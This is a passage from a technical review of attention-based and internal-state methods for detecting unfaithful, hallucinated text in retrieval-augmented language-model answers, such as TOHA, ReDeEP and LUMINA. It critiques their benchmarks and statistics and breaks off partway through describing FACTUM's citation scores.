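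Qi and colleagues support the idea with a proof for a simplified attention layer. They assume that each token's topic is drawn at random from $K$ topics, so neighbouring tokens differ in topic with probability $1 - 1/K$, and they show that a lower bound on the roughness of attention grows in proportion to that probability. But $K$ describes the input text, which is nearly the same for every token of an answer, so the proof doesn't explain why an invented token should have a rougher row than a supported token in the same answer.

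### Four fitted classifiers on the same data

Each RAGTruth task supplied about 800 to 900 labelled responses for training and 150 for testing, and HalluRAG supplied 756 and 162. For comparison, Qi and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression to the lookback ratio, the entropy and the variance of each head's weights. These are the average AUROCs for single tokens over the four test sets:

| Statistic, fitted over all heads | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
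|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Entropy | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Fourier energy | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

These figures all come from fitted classifiers, so they don't measure how accurate an unfitted average or a single head would be. The classifier for RAGTruth's question answering was trained on roughly 175,000 labelled tokens.

The Fourier energy beats the lookback ratio by 1.8, 1.7 and 0.5 points. These margins are small for test sets of about 150 responses, and Qi and colleagues give no error bars. At least one entry also looks like a copying error, because the variance baseline's question-answering results for LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B are identical to four digits.

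Differences between tasks are larger than differences between statistics. Averaged over the three models, the results are:

| Test set | Entropy | Lookback ratio | Fourier energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth question answering | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| RAGTruth data-to-text | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| RAGTruth summaries | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| HalluRAG | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The Fourier energy helps most on summaries, the hardest part of RAGTruth, but few of the words flagged there would be real errors. Qi and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct. Their weakest detectors score just under 0.5, which is what a detector that flags nothing would score if F1 were averaged over the faithful and unfaithful classes. If the reported F1 is averaged this way, the Fourier classifier's 0.59 on LLaMA-2-7B's summaries means an F1 of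 only about 0.2 for the unfaithful tokens.

On windows of eight tokens, the Fourier energy gains about three points on each model, reaching 0.83, 0.86 and 0.88. The lookback ratio gains zero to two points. Entropy stays level on LLaMA-2-7B and loses two to five points on the other two models.

When Qi and colleagues trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another, average AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 for the Fourier energy and from 0.80 to 0.70 for the lookback ratio. Detectors trained on question answering transferred worst. Qi and colleagues suggest that attention is more localised in that task, so the learned weights suit other tasks less well.

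The Fourier classifier performs almost as well when it ignores the document, which raises a question about what the classifiers detect. Using only the part of each row that covers the response, it averages 0.79 on RAGTruth for LLaMA-2-7B, against 0.81 with only the document part and 0.82 with both. On Mistral-7B the three figures are 0.85, 0.87 and 0.87. The document part does matter more, as Qi and colleagues stress, but only by one to three points. Position in the answer may explain part of the 0.79, but Qi and colleagues don't test a classifier that uses only position.

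### LLM-Check and self-attention

Scores without fitted weights have to make do with a fixed formula. The best-known comes from Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*. They start from the determinant of a head's attention map. A token can't attend to later tokens, so the map is triangular and its determinant is just the product of the diagonal entries, which are the weights that tokens give to themselves. For layer $l$ and a prompt and response of $m$ tokens in total, the attention score is

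$$S_l = \sum_{h} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln a^{l,h}_{j,j}$$

The score thus measures self-attention and ignores how the rest of the weight is divided between document and response. With a 4,000-token document and a 200-token answer, about 95% of the score's terms also come from the document and are identical for every answer to that prompt, so only the last 200 terms can differ between answers.

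Studies also disagree about whether strong self-attention indicates a correct answer or a wrong one. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the score to reasoning models, interprets strong self-attention as a sign of coherent reasoning and weak self-attention as a possible hallucination. But Jalilifard and colleagues found that in most heads of Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, tokens in wrong answers attended more to themselves.

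Sriramanan and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B on RAGTruth summaries by several models, with equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful ones. Their attention score had an AUROC of 0.54 on LLaMA-2-7B's own summaries and averaged 0.58 on those by other models. Perplexity, which depends only on word probabilities, had 0.54 and 0.53. On FAVA-Annotation, a set of passages written without a reference document, the attention score reached 0.72. On another part of FAVA, which pairs reference documents with responses containing artificially inserted errors, it reached 0.70 with LLaMA-2-7B and 0.72 with Llama-3, while the entropy of the model's next-word distribution reached 0.74 and 0.79.

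The 0.72 on FAVA-Annotation comes from layer 21. The reported layers for Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B are 19 and 23, and Sriramanan and colleagues note that accuracy can vary widely from one layer to the next. Unless they fixed these layers in advance, they used labels to choose them, so the score is only partly training-free. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* uses a labelled validation set to choose both the layer and the threshold.

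*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) tested the log-determinant head by head on three small models. The log-determinant differed significantly between right and wrong answers in fewer heads than did the largest eigenvalues of a matrix built from the attention graph. But the comparison counted each of ten eigenvalues per head as a separate example, which gave the eigenvalues ten times as much data and made significance easier to reach.

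### TOHA

Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, propose a score called TOHA that uses the boundary between prompt and response. They treat the tokens as points in a graph, where the distance between two tokens is one minus the attention weight between them. They then find the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. Each attention head's score is that total length divided by the number of response tokens. A high score means that the response is loosely connected to the prompt.

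This calculation uses three response tokens from the museum example, with invented weights. "8" gives 0.6 of its weight to the "8" in the leaflet, so its link has length 0.4. "Euros" gives 0.7 to the "8" the model has just written, so it connects to the leaflet through that token, with a link of length 0.3. "Children" gives no token more than 0.1, so its link has length 0.9. The lengths total 1.6, or 0.53 per token.

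The indirect links are an advantage over the context share, because a token that builds on a supported earlier token still counts as attached. But each link depends on one large weight. If a head spreads half its attention evenly over 1,000 document tokens, each gets 0.0005, and the response token appears almost entirely detached. The first token of the input, often an attention sink, is part of the prompt, so by this definition weight on it counts as attachment. Yet Bazarova and colleagues found that, in the heads TOHA picks, unfaithful answers often put strong weight on the first token and faithful answers put less. For the score to work in those heads, faithful answers presumably have even stronger links to other tokens.

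Bazarova and colleagues call TOHA training-free, and it has no fitted weights. But it uses labelled answers to rank the heads by how much higher they score on unfaithful answers than on faithful ones, then averages the scores of the best ones, up to ten. The labelled set has up to 100 answers, and 50 work nearly as well. They also tried a version that needs no hallucination labels, which averages the scores of the four heads with the strongest copying behaviour. A copying head, or induction head, attends to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. They got the idea of using these heads from the labelled version, which often selected them.

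The table gives AUROCs for whole answers by LLaMA-2-7B. MS MARCO is the question-answering part of RAGTruth, and CNN/Daily Mail is the summarization part. CoQA and SQuAD contain questions about a passage, and XSum is a one-sentence summarization task.

| Score | Labels used | MS MARCO | CNN/Daily Mail | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Check attention score | None to fit weights | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
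| TOHA, four copying heads | None for these answers | 0.62 | | 0.89 | | |
| Lookback ratio, selected heads | To pick heads | | | 0.76 | | 0.59 |
| TOHA, selected heads | To pick heads | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Next-word entropy | None | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

On the two RAGTruth sets, TOHA does no better than next-word entropy, which needs neither attention weights nor labels, except on MS MARCO with Mistral-7B (0.76 against 0.68). On the summaries with Mistral-7B, both score 0.60. The copying heads nearly match the selected heads on LLaMA-2-7B, but on Mistral-7B they score 10 points lower on MS MARCO and 12 points lower on CoQA.

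The lookback ratio in the third row comes closest to an unfitted context share, although its heads were still chosen using labels. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same method gave 0.71 on CoQA and 0.58 on XSum. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Bazarova and colleagues reports a plain average of context share or attention entropy over all heads. Bazarova and colleagues did test entropy as a way to choose heads, and the heads that worked best on MS MARCO did not carry over to CoQA.

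TOHA's high results on CoQA and SQuAD partly reflect how Bazarova and colleagues chose the answers. They counted an answer as faithful if it matched the reference answer exactly, and as a hallucination only if it shared little wording with the reference and didn't contain it, and GPT-4o confirmed the error. They left out the answers in between, which are often hard to classify. Exact matches are also likely to be short, so answer length alone might partly separate the two groups, but the comparison includes no length-only baseline.

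### Contradictions and unsupported additions

RAGTruth's annotators marked whether each error contradicts the source or adds baseless information, but most studies merge the two. Qi and colleagues predict only whether a token is hallucinated, and Bazarova and colleagues predict only whether the answer contains a hallucination. Sriramanan and colleagues looked at types of error, but in the FAVA passages that the model wrote without a source document.

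Attention statistics should find invented details more easily than claims that contradict the source. If a model writes that the injured were airlifted when, according to the source, they went by road, it probably attends to the sentence about the injured. The context share could then be high and the link to the prompt short, even though the claim is wrong. An invented detail, such as free entry for children, has no matching sentence for the model to attend to.

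An overall AUROC can hide this, because it is the average of the AUROCs for each type of error, weighted by how common each type is. If 70% of the unfaithful tokens were additions with an AUROC of 0.85, and the rest were contradictions with an AUROC of 0.55, the overall figure would be a respectable 0.76, even though the detector would be barely better than chance at detecting contradictions. This may be happening in RAGTruth, where additions are the more common type, and anyone could check using the published labels.

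*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) comes closest to breaking results down by type of error. It compares unfitted attention scores on "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations in six open models and concludes that they work on both. It also suggests that these scores respond most when the input contains a contradiction or lacks information. The breakdown is still unclear, however, because some researchers use the two terms for contradictions and additions, while others use them for conflicts with the input and with world knowledge.

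### Why one baseline has several scores

Published results for the same baseline can differ by more than the gap between competing methods. All figures below are for responses by LLaMA-2-7B.

| Baseline | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy, question answering | 0.85: fitted, single tokens (Qi and colleagues) | 0.38: fitted, whole answers (Bazarova and colleagues) |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 0.69: GPT-4o-mini as checker, single tokens (Qi and colleagues) | 0.59: entailment model and one extra answer, whole answers (Bazarova and colleagues) |
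| LLM-Check attention score, summaries | 0.54 (Sriramanan and colleagues) | 0.49 (Bazarova and colleagues) |

The entropy results differ most, probably because of the amount of training data. A token-level classifier is trained on about 175,000 labelled tokens. A classifier for whole answers in the same corpus has fewer than 750 labelled examples for more than 1,000 heads, so it can easily learn chance patterns. That would explain how its AUROC can fall below 0.5. Token-level AUROC also includes comparisons between early and late tokens of the same answer, where position helps prediction.

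Names can also mislead, because one name may cover several versions of a method. SelfCheckGPT checks an answer against other answers to the same question, using a commercial model, a small entailment model or the tested model itself. Sriramanan and colleagues got 0.50 on FAVA-Annotation with LLaMA-2-7B as the checker. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* gives separate names to the log-determinant used as a raw score and the log-determinant used as input to a trained classifier. Other comparisons distinguish versions less carefully.

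Pooling tasks can also raise a score, so results on a pooled corpus mean little without results for each task. On all of RAGTruth, TOHA's AUROC is 0.70 for LLaMA-2-7B and 0.80 for LLaMA-2-13B. On question answering alone it is 0.65 and 0.67, and on summaries alone it is 0.56 for both models. TOHA might do very well on the third task, data-to-text, but the pooled score could also be higher because data-to-text responses are unfaithful far more often. At RAGTruth's overall rates (69% for data-to-text and about 30% for the other two tasks), a detector that used only the type of task would score about 0.68.

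### Probabilities, entailment and a model as judge

Token probabilities need no extra computation, and they are a stronger alternative to attention statistics than their reputation suggests. In tests by Bazarova and colleagues, the AUROC of perplexity varies widely, from 0.39 to 0.81. Next-word entropy does better, and on the newer Qwen2.5-7B it beats TOHA on CoQA (0.85 against 0.79), although it drops to 0.47 on SQuAD.

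In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why next-word entropy is unreliable when the model is given a document. Induction heads copy from the document, which supports correct answers and lowers the entropy. But those heads also appear to activate certain neurons that raise it again, so a correct answer copied from the document can look uncertain. Their training-free method adjusts the entropy using an attention-based estimate of how active the induction heads are. Attention may be more useful for correcting a probability score in this way than for detecting errors by itself.

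SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with others that the model gives to the same prompt. Bazarova and colleagues' version does this with an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. The method doesn't check answers against the document, so it misses any error that the model repeats every time. With 20 extra answers, it still does better than TOHA on two of three test sets for Llama-3.1-8B (0.95 against 0.84 on CoQA, and 0.75 against 0.65 on XSum) and worse on SQuAD (0.78 against 0.87). An entailment model that compared the answer with the document would be a more direct test of faithfulness, but neither comparison includes one.

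A language model can also judge the answer. Qi and colleagues tested two methods that do this, SelfCheckGPT and RefChecker, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. RefChecker extracts claims from the answer and checks them against the context. SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.69, 0.69 and 0.73 on the three models, and RefChecker averaged 0.60, 0.61 and 0.63. Both scored well below the fitted classifiers for entropy, the lookback ratio and Fourier energy, although SelfCheckGPT matched or beat the one for variance.

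This comparison favours the classifiers in several ways. They learned RAGTruth's labelling conventions from examples, whereas the judge had to apply its own idea of an unsupported claim. The judge's verdict on a claim also covers the harmless words in it, which lowers its token-level accuracy. If the verdict is a plain yes or no, the AUROC is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of clean tokens passed, so it doesn't reflect the judge's confidence. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is also a small model from 2024.

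Bazarova and colleagues use a stronger judge, GPT-4o, to help label the answers in CoQA, SQuAD and XSum. Its verdicts matched human ones on about 81% of the checked CoQA answers and 85% of the SQuAD answers, while pairs of human annotators agreed about 81% of the time. Because the labels depend partly on GPT-4o, these tests can show that attention scores approach its verdicts with less computation, but not that they improve on them.

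### Memory, speed and access

Storing attention weights quickly becomes impractical. Suppose a model with 1,024 heads writes 200 tokens about a context of 4,000 tokens. At two bytes per weight, the weights on the context alone take

$$1{,}024 \times 200 \times 4{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.6 \text{ GB}$$

Storing one statistic per row takes only 204,800 numbers, or about 0.4 MB. The worst approach is to feed the whole text through the model and keep every head's complete map, including the rows of the document tokens, which takes about 36 GB. It is better to process the document as usual, compute attention weights only for the 200 response rows, and discard each row once its statistic is computed.

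Attention statistics are fast to compute. Sriramanan and colleagues computed their attention score for all 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B in 0.22 seconds per example on one graphics card, against 9.7 seconds for a language model trained to mark errors and 98 seconds for a method that compares several sampled answers. Bazarova and colleagues found that TOHA ran about seven times as fast as SelfCheckGPT with one extra sampled answer. If the analyst didn't record attention during generation, the model has to read the document and the answer again. This takes roughly as much computation as asking the same model for a one-word verdict, so the statistics save a lot of computation only when compared with larger judge models or repeated sampling.

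Access to the attention weights is the harder constraint. Most serving systems use fast attention kernels that don't return the weights, so an operator has to run some layers in a slower mode or add code to extract what the statistic needs. Providers of closed models don't return attention weights at all. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) cites the need for this access as a drawback of attention detectors and proposes a method that requires only the model's output scores for each possible next token, which some providers expose.

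Another workaround is to have an open model read the closed model's answer. Sriramanan and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B read GPT-4's summaries from RAGTruth, and the attention score reached 0.64, their best result on that corpus. But judging from the reported percentages, the test set had only about 54 summaries, half of them faithful. That makes the standard error about 0.08, so the result is barely distinguishable from chance.

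### Which models researchers have tested

The evidence on faithfulness comes mostly from models released in 2023 and 2024. Qi and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 and the first Mistral-7B, largely because RAGTruth contains responses by those models. Bazarova and colleagues added Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but had to generate and label new answers for them, so these two models have no RAGTruth results. TOHA scored between 0.65 and 0.87 on them, and its lead over the baselines was smaller than on LLaMA-2. The newest text models in the studies covered so far, such as Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS 20B, date from 2025, and Qwen3-32B was tested without documents.

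*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) applied the same statistics to speech, measuring the share and entropy of attention on an audio recording while Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B transcribed or translated it. Logistic regressions on these statistics beat earlier baselines by up to 0.23 in area under the precision-recall curve on in-domain data, and using about 100 attention heads generalised better than using all of them. But performance varied by model, and each task needed its own training labels.

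## Does attention to a passage show that the model used it?

High attention on a passage does not show that the model used it. The weight determines how much of a token's value vector a head takes in, but the effect on the next word also depends on what that vector contains and on what later layers add. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, examined unfaithful answers by LLaMA-2-7B and found that the model had attended to the relevant part of the document in 77.5% of cases. Some newer detectors therefore combine attention with measures of what happens later in the model. Others ignore attention and test whether changing the document changes the prediction.

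### From attention weight to the next word

While the model writes a token, each head adds one vector to the running representation of the current position $i$:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the representation of token $j$ as it enters the layer, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix specific to the head. The product $W_{OV}x_j$ is what the head would output if it attended only to token $j$. Researchers call the running representation the residual stream, because every part of every layer adds its output to it.

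The weights $a_{i,j}$ come from queries and keys, but they multiply value vectors, which come from a separate matrix. A token can therefore have a large weight and contribute little, either because its value vector is short or because that vector points in a direction that hardly affects the choice of word.

Suppose that when the model is about to write the museum's price, a head attends to only two tokens, the "8" in the leaflet and the word "Admission" in the response so far. For simplicity, each vector has two coordinates. The first raises the score of "8", and the second raises the score of "9", a price the model remembers from training.

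| Token | Weight | Vector | Weight times vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "8" in the leaflet | 0.8 | (0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| "Admission" in the response | 0.2 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.8) |

"Admission" has a quarter of the weight but contributes twice as much. If nothing else affected the two candidates, the softmax would give "9" a probability of 0.60, even though the head's mass share is 0.8 in favour of the leaflet.

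Later layers can also override a head that does pass on the right price. If the leaflet's "8" had the vector (3, 0), the head would add 2.4 to the score of "8", giving it a probability of 0.83. If a later layer then added 3 to the score of "9", the probability of "8" would fall to 0.20. The attention row is the same in every version of the example, so the mass share, lookback ratio and entropy are the same too.

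The addition could come from another head or from one of the feed-forward networks, which follow the heads in each layer. These networks process each position separately, without attending to other tokens. Sun and colleagues, following earlier research, treat them as the main store of parametric knowledge.

### The "attention is not explanation" dispute

Researchers argued over a similar question in 2019, using much smaller models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer on tasks such as text classification and question answering. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output with respect to the word and the change in output when the word is removed. The correlations were generally weak. They also shuffled the weights, or searched for weights as different as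 possible from the originals, and the prediction often barely changed. They argued that a set of weights can't be the explanation for a prediction if very different weights would have produced the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights one example at a time while keeping the rest of the network fixed, so there was no reason to think a trained model would ever produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter first replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On some of the data sets accuracy hardly changed, so the task didn't need attention and those data sets couldn't be used to settle the question.

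On the others, they trained complete models to make similar predictions with very different attention, and partly succeeded. They then gave both sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word on its own. The original weights helped this network more than the deliberately different ones, so the learned weights did contain information about which words matter.

These results are compatible. An attention statistic can help detect unfaithful text if it correlates with errors, even if no single attention row explains the word it helped to produce. Showing that a particular sentence in an answer came from a particular passage requires stronger evidence.

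### The right passage and the wrong answer

A model can attend to the leaflet's opening hours and still give the wrong hours for Monday. Its stored knowledge can also outweigh the right sentence, as in the price example. The context share could be high in both cases.

Sun and colleagues studied RAGTruth answers in which LLaMA-2-7B-Chat had hallucinated. They cut each document into spans and found the span with the highest average attention while the model was writing the hallucinated text. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this span could serve as evidence of the annotated conflict. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model mostly loses information it has already attended to, and suggest that some heads may suppress what others copy.

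The figure is less informative than it looks because it is reported without a comparison. GPT-4o might also approve many randomly chosen spans, especially long ones, and attention might find the relevant span even more often when the answer is faithful.

Huang and colleagues found similar evidence in models' output probabilities. They gave models questions with documents that contained the answers, and examined the first token of each wrong answer. The correct token ranked second to fourth in 43% of these cases, with a probability on average only 0.14 below the top token's, and it was in the top ten in 66%. The models were also less certain when they were wrong, with an average top probability of 0.25, compared with 0.41 for correct answers.

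Huang and colleagues conclude that the models identify the relevant tokens but give them too little probability. In about a third of the wrong answers, though, the correct token wasn't in the top ten. A high rank alone doesn't prove that the model used the document, because a model can rank the correct answer highly from memory.

Their remedy, DAGCD (Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding), raises the probability of document tokens that attract attention. It adds a bonus to the model's next-word distribution $P$:

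$$P' = P + \alpha\, H(P)\, U$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of the distribution, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the bonus grows with the model's uncertainty. $U$ divides the bonus among document tokens according to the attention they receive from ten selected heads, and only the model's ten most likely next tokens can receive it. The factor $\alpha$ is 2 for base models and 4 for models trained to follow instructions. Suppose a base model gives "9" a probability of 0.40 and "8" a probability of 0.30, the rescaled entropy is 0.36, and $U$ gives "8" a share of 0.8. The score of "8" rises to 0.30 + 2 × 0.36 × 0.8, or 0.88, and the model writes "8".

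DAGCD improved exact-match accuracy by 17.67% on base models and by 2.25% on instruction-tuned ones. Selecting the attention heads requires labelled examples, but 100 were enough. Huang and colleagues trained and tested a logistic regression on cases where adding the document had turned a wrong answer into a right one. It identified which document tokens belonged to the answer with an AUROC above 0.99, even on other data sets. The AUROC therefore shows that attention marks the answer when the model is copying it successfully, but detecting when copying has failed is much harder.

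### ReDeEP's two scores

ReDeEP finds which parts of the document an attention head attends to, then checks whether the generated token resembles them. This gives an external context score, which ReDeEP combines with a parametric knowledge score that measures how much the feed-forward networks change the prediction. The method assumes that the retrieved document is accurate and relevant.

1. For each selected head, take the attention weights on the document and keep the 10% of tokens with the highest weights.
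2. Average the final-layer vectors of those tokens.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and the final-layer vector of the response token. This is the external context score $E$.
4. For each selected layer, convert the residual stream into a distribution over possible next words, once before the feed-forward network and once after it. Researchers call this conversion the logit lens. It applies the model's own final output step to an intermediate vector.
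5. Measure the difference between the two distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is the parametric knowledge score $K$.
6. Add up the parametric scores and subtract the context scores:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \sum_{l} K_l - \beta \sum_{l,h} E_{l,h}$$

The answer's score is the average over its tokens. A high score means the feed-forward networks changed the prediction a lot and the generated text was not very similar to the passages the heads attended to.

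The external context score largely avoids the problem of heads with opposite signs. In LLaMA-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average score on faithful RAGTruth responses than on unfaithful ones. But part of this difference could come from the task, because data-to-text responses are unfaithful much more often than responses to the other tasks and might also score lower for unrelated reasons.

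The heads most strongly associated with faithfulness tended to be copying heads, whose weight matrices make the model more likely to output the token they attend to. An analyst can rank heads by how strongly they copy using only the model's weights, without labels.

Sun and colleagues report how well each score works separately. These are the AUROC values for whole RAGTruth answers:

| Model | Parametric knowledge score only | External context score only | Both |
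|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |

In the token-level version of ReDeEP, the external context score accounts for most of the performance, and adding the parametric score gains only one or two points. A second version works on chunks of text instead of tokens. For each response chunk, it finds the document chunk that receives the most attention from it and compares the two with a separate embedding model. Adding the parametric score to this version gains 4 to 10 points. *InterpDetect* (2025) reuses both scores but computes them only for chunks, because scoring every token takes a lot of compute and misses some of the surrounding context.

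ReDeEP isn't training-free, although it has no large trained classifier. On RAGTruth, Sun and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose the numbers of heads and layers and the balance between the two scores. The token version worked best with 1 head and 10 feed-forward layers on LLaMA-2-7B, but with 3 heads and 30 layers on Llama-3-8B.

### ReDeEP's intervention tests

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the heads and feed-forward networks cause the errors, which a correlation between these scores and errors can't show. They replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random noise. Separately, they multiplied by ten the output of the five feed-forward networks most strongly linked to hallucination. As controls, they did the same to nearby heads in the same layers and to feed-forward networks in adjacent layers. They then measured how much each change lowered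 the probability the model assigned to a set of faithful answers. Disrupting the selected parts had a much larger effect than disrupting the controls.

This shows that the selected components matter for producing faithful text, but not that they caused the unfaithful answers, because the test used only faithful ones. A tenfold increase is also far outside the normal range and could damage almost any output.

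Their method for correcting answers is a more relevant test. When a token's score exceeds a threshold, the method amplifies the copying heads and weakens the selected feed-forward networks, with multipliers of 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with the originals, and its verdicts suggest that the method reduced hallucinations somewhat.

One of their results doesn't fit the name "parametric knowledge". They selected faithful answers to questions that the model could also answer without the document, so it had the relevant knowledge. The parametric score was lower for these answers than for hallucinated ones. The score plausibly measures how much the feed-forward networks change the prediction, and that change may be small when stored knowledge and the document agree.

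Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, used the same two scores to find the layers where faithful and unfaithful tokens diverge. The balance between the scores is almost the same for both kinds of token in the early layers but differs in the middle-to-late layers. In those later layers, they increased the attention weights of tokens whose value vectors resemble those of the most attended document tokens.

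On HotpotQA, this raised context recall, a measure of how well answers follow the supplied text, from 60.3 to 73.1. The attention weights in these layers therefore affect the answer. Shi and colleagues describe their method as the best on all six data sets, but in their results another method is slightly ahead on two of them, NQ and TriviaQA.

### LUMINA and the random document

Yeh and colleagues object to choosing heads and layers for each model and data set, and ReDeEP's varying settings support their objection. They also criticize Sun and colleagues for linking their scores to hallucination without checking that the scores measure use of the document or of stored knowledge. Yeh and colleagues' own method, LUMINA, doesn't use attention weights.

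LUMINA runs the model twice on the same question and answer, once with the retrieved document and once with a random one, usually the document from another question. At each token this gives two next-word distributions, $P$ with the real document and $Q$ with the random one. The external context score is the squared maximum mean discrepancy between them, a distance that takes account of how similar the words are. With the cosine kernel that Yeh and colleagues use, it simplifies to

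$$\mathcal{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| \mu_P - \mu_Q \right\|^2, \qquad \mu_P = \sum_v P(v)\, \frac{e_v}{\|e_v\|}$$

where $e_v$ is the embedding of word $v$, and $\mu_Q$ is the same average under $Q$. In practice they include only the 100 most probable tokens.

Suppose the model gives "8" a probability of 0.9 and "9" a probability of 0.1 with the leaflet, and 0.2 and 0.8 with a random document. If the embeddings of the two digits have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the score is ½ × 0.7² × 0.8, or 0.20. The same shift between two words with a similarity of 0 would score 0.49. Changing one digit to another therefore scores lower than changing to an unrelated word, even when the digit is the whole answer.

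The internal knowledge score measures how late the final prediction emerges. At each layer $l$, the logit lens gives the probability $p_l$ of the word that the complete model ranks first, and the score compares it with that word's final probability $p_L$:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} \left(1 - \min\{p_l/p_L,\, 1\}\right) l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l / H_l}$$

$H_l$ is the entropy of the prediction at layer $l$. The internal score is high if the predicted token emerges only in the late layers. LUMINA scales this score down if the token in the answer wasn't the model's first choice. The hallucination score is half the internal score minus half the external score, averaged over the answer.

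The name "internal knowledge" may be too specific for this score. Late layers contain attention heads as well as feed-forward networks, so copying a word from the document in a late layer would also raise the score.

Yeh and colleagues tested whether the scores measure what they should by deriving four predictions and checking each on four models, using RAGTruth data:

| Score | Prediction | t-statistics across the four models |
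|---|---|---|
| External context | Higher with documents than without | 73 to 94 |
| External context | Higher for summaries than for question answering | 6 to 28 |
| Internal knowledge | Higher without documents than with them | 91 to 109 |
| Internal knowledge | Higher for data-to-text than for summaries | 8 to 16 |

All four predictions held for every model. The comparisons with and without documents are the most convincing because they directly change what the model has available. The comparisons between tasks also rely on the reasonable but unproven assumptions that summarising depends more on the document than question answering does, and that data-to-text needs more stored knowledge than summarising.

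Some of the differences between tasks are also small. The tests used more than 65,000 tokens, so if these were split evenly between the two tasks, a t-statistic of 6 would correspond to a difference of only about 0.05 standard deviations. Tokens from the same answer are not independent, which inflates the t-statistics.

LUMINA's best results are on HalluRAG, where its AUROC is above 0.9 for all three models, against 0.68 to 0.79 for ReDeEP. The test is small, however. The reported precision of detectors that flag every answer implies 79 answers per model:

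| Model | Unfaithful answers out of 79 | LUMINA | Length-normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 20 | 0.915 | 0.910 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 12 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 0.990 | 0.919 |

With 12 unfaithful answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.92 is about 0.06. LUMINA and the entropy baseline are practically tied on LLaMA-2-7B, and the gap on Mistral-7B depends on ten answers. On RAGTruth, which has many more unfaithful answers, LUMINA's AUROC ranges from 0.745 to 0.857.

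LUMINA comes close to being training-free. Its main setting weights the two scores equally, a choice Yeh and colleagues kept partly because it did well in their tests. A different weighting was better for two of the four models, but the loss from equal weighting was less than 0.025 in area under the precision-recall curve. The choice of random document also made little difference, with a standard deviation below 0.0025 in the results across five documents.

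In the second pass the model has to process another document, but LUMINA still took less time than ReDeEP. On an Nvidia H100 graphics card, it needed 0.54 to 0.88 seconds per answer, against 0.72 to 1.17 for ReDeEP. Yeh and colleagues attribute the difference to ReDeEP storing complete attention maps and applying the logit lens twice per layer.

Swapping the document tests influence better than attention weight does, but a document can influence an answer that contradicts it. If a model misreads the leaflet and writes that the museum opens on Monday, a random document would probably change that prediction too, so the external context score would be high. The error analysis is consistent with this. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 sort 50 of the unfaithful answers that LUMINA missed, and it attributed 64% to generally low hallucination scores on summaries. Most of the text in such summaries follows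 the document, which hides the part that contradicts it.

### FACTUM and wrong citations

A citation can be wrong even if the sentence before it is true. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that correctly states an adult dose of 100 mg but cites a document that lists 10 mg. The paper tests whether a model's internals reveal such errors when the model writes the citation number.

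The models were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each wrote long reports from up to 15 documents. Llama-3.1-70B labelled the citations and agreed reasonably well with human assessors (a mean kappa of 0.68 on 100 citations). The smaller model produced 208 correct and 93 wrong citations, and the larger one 465 and 107. FACTUM computes four scores for each citation:

- Contextual alignment is a variant of ReDeEP's external context score. It averages the final-layer vectors of all document tokens, weighted by attention, and compares the result with the vector of the citation.
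- Attention sink usage is the weight on the first token of the input.
- Parametric force is the length of the vector that the feed-forward network adds to the residual stream.
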